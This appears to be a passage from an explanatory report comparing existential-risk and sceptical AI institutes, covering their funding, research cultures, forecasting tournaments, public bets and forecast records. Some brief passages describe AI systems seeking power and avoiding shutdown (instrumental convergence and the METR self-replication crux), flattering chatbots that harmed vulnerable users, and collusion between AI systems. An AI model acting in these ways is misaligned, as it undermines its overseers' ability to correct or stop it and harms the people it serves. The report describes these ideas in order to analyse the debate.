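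Even so, the sums are far larger than those for most sceptical research. Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, nearly half the money DAIR launched with. Small grants have also helped to build the existential-risk field. From 2017 until it announced its closure, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants averaging about $43,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

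Some funders have a stake in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and the OpenAI Foundation, which will give about $250 million in 2026 by the digest's estimate, owns a large part of OpenAI. It is therefore fair to ask these institutes the same questions about independence that critics ask of Altman and Amodei. But these stakes are a poor reason to call the institutes' warnings a sales pitch, since Tallinn wants speed limits on AI, off-switches and committees with a veto, all of which could cost AI companies money.

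Funders' forecasts also affect which institutes exist. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a team that plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years, though its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. Coefficient Giving's staff also look for organisations they think should exist and help create them. If short timelines prove wrong, some of those organisations will have been created to deal with an emergency that didn't happen.

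### Questions, evidence and the burden of proof

| | Existential-risk institutes | Sceptical institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Could AI destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and how can people prevent it? | Are claims about AI true, and what does AI do to people and institutions? |
| Evidence they trust | Arguments about how very capable systems would behave, trends, laboratory demonstrations | Records of systems in use, tests on real work, history |
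| Burden of proof | Developers must show that a system won't cause a catastrophe | Whoever announces AGI must show it; views differ on regulation |
| Methods | Scenarios, forecasts, technical research | Audits, field studies, history, checks on companies' claims |
| Remedies | Alignment, pauses, limits on computing, treaties | Resilience, labour and data protection, sometimes refusing AI |
| Funders | Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and other technology fortunes | Universities, research grants, charitable foundations |
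| Budgets | About $550 million from the main funders in 2025 | No total; DAIR had $3.7 million at launch |

The table simplifies both groups. Van Rooij and Guest's impossibility proof is as theoretical as MIRI's work, and the Center for AI Safety helped to build the Remote Labor Index, which measures performance on paid work and is the kind of test an auditor might run. The budgets also omit LeCun's well-funded company.

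The two kinds of institute use different evidence because they ask different questions. A typical argument for existential risk starts with an AI that is far more capable than people and has a goal its makers didn't intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so the AI would try to gain power and avoid shutdown, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. Nobody can check the whole argument against the record of a deployed system, because if it is right, the first clear case could itself be the existential catastrophe. An auditor can compare the predictions of a hospital's sepsis tool with what happened to the patients, but learns little from this about machines that don't exist yet.

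Sceptics are right that long arguments are fragile. If each of five necessary steps has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion has only a 33% chance. But there may be several routes to the same disaster, and multiplying the probabilities along only one of them would underestimate the risk.

The disagreement about the burden of proof is partly about what to do when evidence is scarce. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, suggests that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is that an AI risk will occur, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers needn't add up to 100%. Suppose an analyst gives a weight of 5% to the evidence for a catastrophe and 35% to the evidence against, and assigns the remaining 60% to neither. In the method CSET recommends, the "belief" in a catastrophe is 5%, and its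 "plausibility" is 65%, which is the 5% plus the unassigned 60%. People who worry about extinction tend to act on something like the 65%, and sceptics on something like the 5%.

The two groups don't divide neatly, though, over who should bear the burden of proof in regulation. AI Now has argued that companies should have to show that their products do no harm, which is close to what the Future of Life Institute wants for superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restrictions that act before any harm has appeared. They also doubt that anyone can predict AI's social effects well enough to know which harms to prevent. They point out that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which didn't happen on the scale they feared, while few expected the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some vulnerable users. They therefore prefer resilience, which doesn't depend on predicting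 the specific danger.

### How separate are the two fields?

Academics usually describe the divide as AI safety versus AI ethics. Safety researchers mostly study how to control capable systems, and ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and present harms. These labels don't fit this debate perfectly, since the Princeton group and ARC Prize don't clearly belong to either field.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community" with shared moral values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace this through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their introduction, they imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes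 a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers. By then, the community has also shaped her idea of what counts as a good argument. Large grants from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund sped up the community's growth in 2022. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community kept growing.

This explains well how an unusual set of concerns reached governments so quickly. It can't show that the concerns are mistaken, and the same method would work just as well on sceptics, who also have shared institutions, journals and values. According to Princeton CITP, Ahmed did the research with colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which Narayanan directs. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that people from Data & Society introduced, according to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting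 AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Safety researchers may find it harder to dismiss the criticism in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that by building their own intellectual world outside universities they escaped academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the selected papers had keywords from both fields. Among researchers with more than one paper, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with the roughly half expected if they had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

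That divide is real, but the study makes it look sharper than it is. Of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers, 51% had published on both subjects. The study's percentages are exactly what we would get if every researcher counted belonged to one of two camps, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left out the 51% or assigned each of them to a side. Most scientists also work mainly with people in their own speciality, so the same figure for two neighbouring fields without such a dispute would be a useful comparison.

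Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But the share was still 53% when they shuffled the field labels at random, because a few prolific people connect almost any research network. A more informative result is that 16.9% of safety-ethics author pairs were linked by a chain of five collaborations, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

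AI ethics and AI safety researchers overlap more in their topics than in their co-authors. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The management of workers by algorithm and people's inability to appeal against automated decisions came up almost only in ethics papers, while self-improving AI and collusion between AI systems came up almost only in safety papers. Researchers in both fields worried about unexplained decisions, weak governance, misuse and unreliable benchmarks, so they share the sceptics' complaint about construct validity.

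The wording of the abstracts has also become more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may explain part of this by making all scientific prose sound the same. One person classified all the papers, and another reader might classify them differently.

Sceptical and existential-risk institutes disagree partly over the term "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition of it as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, a study of a faulty sepsis tool is safety research. They point out that the definition doesn't match how safety organisations often talk about their own field.

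### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out why well-informed people disagree so much about the danger. In 2022 it held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, discussed threats to humanity for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. Some readers suspected that the two sides had never properly understood each other, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive experiment in April and May 2023.

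For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all eleven had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and similar experts. For eight weeks the two groups argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

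The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A disaster that killed most people but allowed recovery wouldn't count. The table gives the median answers to this and other questions.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
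| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI beats people at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other very severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. But three of the six people who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI seriously after GPT-4 came out, rather than because of anything a sceptic had told them.

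The participants also looked for "cruxes", events before the end of 2030 that would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 candidates. The best one for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. To judge a crux, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how far apart two people would expect to be once they knew the answer:

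expected gap = P(yes) × gap if yes + P(no) × gap if no

In one typical pair, the estimates were 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, the worried person would go up to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly move, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If it didn't, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining the pair's forecasts gave "yes" a 22% chance, so

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

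Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly lower figure, 21.5. By either calculation, the best question found would close only about a twentieth of the gap, mainly because the worried side would become less worried if nothing happened.

Events that dominate public arguments about AGI were even less useful for narrowing the disagreement. Short-term economic growth made almost no difference, and AI solving new mathematics problems would, if anything, have moved the two sides slightly further apart. By that measure, the proofs of October 2026 matter very little to the argument about extinction, despite their great importance to the argument about AGI.

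Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mostly to different expectations about the longer term. The two sides disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted demonstrations.

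The experiment was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed with each other. Open Philanthropy funded it, and its staff recommended participants for the worried group and reading for the sceptics. The sceptics therefore had more exposure than usual to the other side's case, which makes it more striking that they barely changed their views. It is fairly common for opponents not to change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done joint research with opponents, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% that nobody had, and the rest that it was complicated.

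These sceptics also differ from those who dispute claims of AGI. They thought it 90% likely that AI would outperform people at most kinds of valuable thinking by 2100, a slightly higher estimate than the worried group's. But they doubted that this would lead to catastrophe soon afterwards.

### What the rivals agree on

In July 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. They were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, then drafted an essay with Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

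The essay sets out eleven points of agreement. Several of them depend on the term "strong AGI", which the group defined as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Their shared expectations included the following:

- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system might match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and possibly on ARC-AGI-3 as well.
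- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year most people would still have jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently.
- AI would matter at least as much as the internet.

The first two are claims about what might happen, so they are hard to get wrong. The third is a forecast, and the *AI 2027* team barely accepted it. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was then 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. By November 2026 their group expected much faster progress, so the two sides already agree on less. OpenAI's mathematical results from October also cast some doubt on the sentence about new science, though people had chosen the problems.

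The agreements about policy may last longer, because most don't depend on a date. All the authors said that nobody has solved alignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also thought it would be dangerous if a company's AI improved rapidly in secret.

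The two sides still disagreed about what happens near strong AGI. Both accepted that strong AGI wouldn't be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't think a laboratory can build it by scaling up language models, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The other three thought that automated AI research would probably lead to superintelligence within ten years. They also expected every safeguard except alignment to fail as AI became more superhuman, which is why they care much more about alignment than Kapoor and Narayanan do.

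Practical cooperation between the two kinds of institute goes beyond the essay. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count the UK AI Security Institute among safety organisations, and one of its researchers, David Africa, was a grader for CRUX. All three founders of STABL contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. Kapoor and colleagues say STABL will also work with organisations in the other corners of their chart. METR, whose graph supports short timelines, also ran the experiment on programmers that sceptics often cite.

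### Facts and values

A rough way to separate sceptical institutes from existential-risk institutes is to ask whether they would still disagree if they accepted the same forecasts. Much of the argument between Kapoor and Kokotajlo would disappear, because they disagree about questions of fact, even if the answers are years away. These include how fast AI can improve itself, whether it needs experience of the real world, and which safeguards would hold. The complaint that talk of extinction takes money from work on present harms is also a factual claim. The two groups have mostly different main donors, which is a little evidence against that claim, though attention from politicians is harder to divide.

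Even if the two groups agreed on the probability of an existential catastrophe, they could still disagree about what to do. If such a catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the worried group's final estimate of 20% would imply an expected loss of 1.6 billion lives, and the sceptics' 0.12% would imply about 10 million. Several of the sceptics recognised that this is still an enormous loss, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Others distrust any calculation that multiplies a tiny, uncertain probability by a vast harm. Experiments on AI can't resolve this disagreement because it is about how to make decisions.

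The clearest differences in values concern whose interests count and who should make decisions about AI. Longtermists think even a small risk of extinction outweighs almost anything else, because extinction would prevent all future people from being born. DAIR and AI Now care more about how harm and power are distributed among people alive today. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed three companies might satisfy someone who worries only about losing control of AI, but it would be close to AI Now's worst case. Audrey Watters's argument for refusing AI would apply even if AI were safe and worked well.

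The disagreement about remedies depends heavily on facts, not only on values. If restrictions on AI gain only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, someone who cares only about preventing extinction has a strong reason to fund resilience as well. Someone who cares mainly about hospitals and schools, which are slow to adapt, has a reason to want restrictions if they can gain several years.

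## Whose forecasts have come closer?

Many disagreements between sceptics and their opponents began as forecasts, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare the two sides' records. A fair comparison requires forecasts that specify the event, the date and a probability in advance. The scorer must also count misses in both directions, because someone who predicts a breakthrough every year will eventually be right.

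The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens:

(0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025

(0.60 − 1)² = 0.16

If the event hadn't happened, the two forecasters would have scored 0.0025 and 0.36, so one surprise is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If each repeated their forecast for many such events, the second would do better overall only if more than about a third of the events happened.

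Few public statements about AGI can be scored like this. Executives tend to give a date without a probability, and sceptics often give neither.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity did meet these conditions. Its 169 participants gave probabilities for 172 questions, 38 of which had answers by the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These included questions on four AI benchmarks. The table shows the chance each group gave to what happened.

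| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school pupils. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for an unofficial gold medal, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*.

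Treating each percentage as a yes-or-no forecast gives an average Brier score of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But the four misses aren't independent. Participants made their forecasts just before ChatGPT came out, and anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all four.

Some people who feared AI also underestimated its progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16%, according to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a 2022 record of forecasts. That forecast would have a Brier score of 0.71, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

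The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend, which gives some support to forecasters who rely on METR's graph. Accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely people thought a catastrophe was, so the results don't favour either side of the argument about extinction.

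### What the surveys asked

Sceptics have often cited a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only current approaches and set no deadline, so a respondent who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2030 could still have agreed with the majority.

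The survey records what researchers believed in early 2025, before most of the results that now matter. The longest time horizon METR had measured was then about an hour, and it has since risen to 27 hours. Whether that rise counts against the 76% depends on what they took "current approaches" to mean. If they meant training ever larger networks on more text, they look largely right, since OpenAI soon retired its biggest model of that kind. If they also meant training models to reason through problems with checkable answers, which laboratories were already doing, their doubts look much weaker.

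A survey from December 2024 is easier to check. More than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, but AI solved a major open problem in September 2026.

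Forecasts made much closer to the event were hardly better. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that days before AI proved the hypothesis in November, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. After the proof, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz (2026) considers this an overreaction in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. If the problem is still open in 2028, the market's new forecast will score much worse than its old one.

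### The medians of 2050 and 2047

The most careful recent survey on AGI itself ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its panel of experts and superforecasters estimated when more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

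- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

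People often quote 2050 without the condition. With the condition included, the chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The milestone is also far stricter than "most intellectual work". An AI that beat people in every office job except one would not meet it, so someone could expect AI to take over most office work by 2035 and still answer 2050.

The panel's short-term forecasts soon looked too slow. When the survey opened, METR's longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel also answered before Astra and the autumn's mathematical results, and might well give earlier dates now. But underestimating progress on software tasks doesn't necessarily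 make the panel wrong about the occupations that are hardest to automate.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage set out the terms of their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide, which may take months.

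The judges can count a task that nobody has attempted if AI could do it with no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't qualify. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on robots.

The table gives a rough judgement of each task in December 2026. Only the panel's ruling will count.

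| | Task | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Unclear |
| 2 | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Unclear, but probably close |
| 3 | Write short biographies and obituaries to *New York Times* standard, with no unsupported claims | Unclear |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it | Done by Astra for the simple ARC games |
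| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unclear |
| 6 | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Length within reach, freedom from bugs unproven |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-level fiction and non-fiction with little or no human help | No sign of success |
| 8 | Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human help | No sign of success |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed |
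| 10 | Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check | Close |

Marcus wrote in September, in a post quoted by gleem, that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He may still be right, but the results that matter most for tasks 9 and 10 came later.

Samples of good work can't settle the tasks about films, obituaries and legal briefs, because each task forbids made-up facts. A model that writes nineteen sound briefs but cites a nonexistent case in the twentieth has arguably failed. Metaculus forecasters give a 99% chance that AI will reliably answer questions about novels before 2030, but the bet ends two years earlier.

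For task 6, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers that had early access to Astra, called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". But Latent Space's testers are experts, while the task requires a bug-free program for someone who couldn't spot bugs.

Brundage's best hope on task 9 is in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have done it without months of expert guidance. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he guided the pair to the right setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His role was larger than the "little or no human involvement" that task 9 allows.

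OpenAI's October papers fit the wording better, since most began with a single prompt. But the judges would have to accept mathematics as science and agree that one of the results had shifted a paradigm. Philosophers have already begun a similar debate. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something should count as a proof only if it gives people understanding, which they say the AI proofs haven't done.

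The outlook for task 10 is clearer. According to Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Riemann proof came with 17.4 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. That is more than eight times as long as mathlib, the library of checked mathematics that people spent years building. But the bet requires the system to convert old proofs by other people, and Marcus and Brundage later clarified that it must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. A system that succeeds with 95% of papers would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right (0.95²⁰).

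Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. He therefore needs it to complete at least one of the three hardest creative tasks (7, 8 and 9), and if it completes only one of them, it must also complete all seven others. The odds he accepted make sense only if he puts his chance of winning above 20,000 / 22,000, or 91%. In January 2025 forecasters gave him 17%, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Marcus still seems more likely to win, mainly because the last few tasks are so hard. Both men agreed that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but failure wouldn't show the opposite, because AI could do most office work without ever winning an Oscar.

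Marcus's earlier terms were easier for AI to meet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, offered a bet in which AI needed to pass only three of five tests. Metaculus forecasters give AI a 96% chance of managing at least three of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030.

### The company leaders

Executives' claims with deadlines have a poor record. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven predictions. Five had been settled by 4 September 2026, and only one of those, about an Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The four misses were Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code by then, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists.

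The site picks "the loudest public predictions", which probably lowers the success rate. It is also debatable whether "join the workforce" was false in 2025, since programmers were already delegating work to agents. The three executives gave no probabilities, so their claims can't be given exact Brier scores. If we read each claim as a 90% forecast, it scores 0.81, almost the same as the superforecasters' 0.82 on the tournament's four AI benchmarks, although the superforecasters erred in the opposite direction.

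The executives do better when forecasts are scored by how far off they were, which a yes-or-no score ignores. Predicting an event a year too early is a much smaller error than predicting 2054 for something that happened in 2026. Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months would have been a fairly accurate forecast for six to 18 months. AI did go on to write about 90% of the code for Anthropic's own coding agent, though not for programmers everywhere.

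Some of the industry's forecasts were right or even too cautious. Altman said in 2025 that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, no model could do things people can't, and the new proofs met that standard about four years early. OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026, and Latent Space reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said Astra was one. That is OpenAI's assessment of its own system, and outsiders have no agreed test for an intern.

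Todd is not neutral either. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he concludes in his article that he and nearly everyone else had been too cautious. But he reports his own wrong forecasts, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a major open problem by December 2027.

### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusual among short-timeline forecasts because it contains so many checkable numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. Averaged across categories, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the group preferred the lower figure. In August 2026 it revised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

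The table compares some of the predictions with what happened.

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Largest company's annualised revenue of $38 billion | September 2026 | About $65 billion |
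| AI speeds up AI software research 1.9 times | End of 2026 | Perhaps 1.7 times at Anthropic |
| An 80% time horizon of about three working weeks | End of 2026 | Probably under ten hours for public models |

The best SWE-bench score was 72% when the scenario came out. The scenario forecast a gain of 13 points, but the actual gain was 2.5 points, about a fifth of that.

The last row is an estimate. METR's original study found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would turn today's 50% horizon of 27 hours into an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. The scenario's three working weeks is 120 hours, more than four doublings above that. At the current pace, public models are about 15 months behind the scenario, though METR has changed its tasks and companies may have better models they haven't released. The prediction came from a typical run of the forecasting model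 behind the scenario.

Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, and it did much better than the researchers who did not expect AI to produce anything like this year's mathematics until the 2050s. It describes what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, though their median dates were later. Its boldest claims, that AI will take over AI research and then become superintelligent, are about 2027, and its accurate revenue forecast for 2026 is only weak evidence for them.

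### What each side got right

People with short timelines were most accurate about what models would be able to do. They expected existing trends to continue, and most continued or steepened. They were also more accurate about revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, according to Todd, but the two companies had already passed $100 billion in July.

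AI progress on benchmarks has sometimes been slower than forecast. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI helped to analyse, the median forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% against an actual 81%), close for FrontierMath, and too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

Sceptics were right that better models would not quickly transform the economy. Growth and employment figures show no large effect so far, which fits the sceptics' view that AI would spread slowly. They deserve only limited credit for this, because most forecasters, including Todd, expected the same. Executives were most clearly wrong in their early claims about agents at work, and the sceptics who distrusted those claims were right.

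Marcus correctly predicted where AI would advance fastest but badly underestimated how far it would get. In 2024 he predicted that methods based on checking answers would help mathematics more than other fields, and they have. But that September, according to Häggström, he rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. In 2025 he dismissed a forecast by Eric Schmidt as "pure fantasy", though Schmidt was one of the few to predict this year's progress in mathematics.

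*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026) is the best test of the remaining disagreement. The bet is whether US economic output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. Growth counts from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't be enough. At those odds, MacAskill's side should expect to profit if the chance of such growth is above 20%, so he could think it unlikely and still be right to bet on it.
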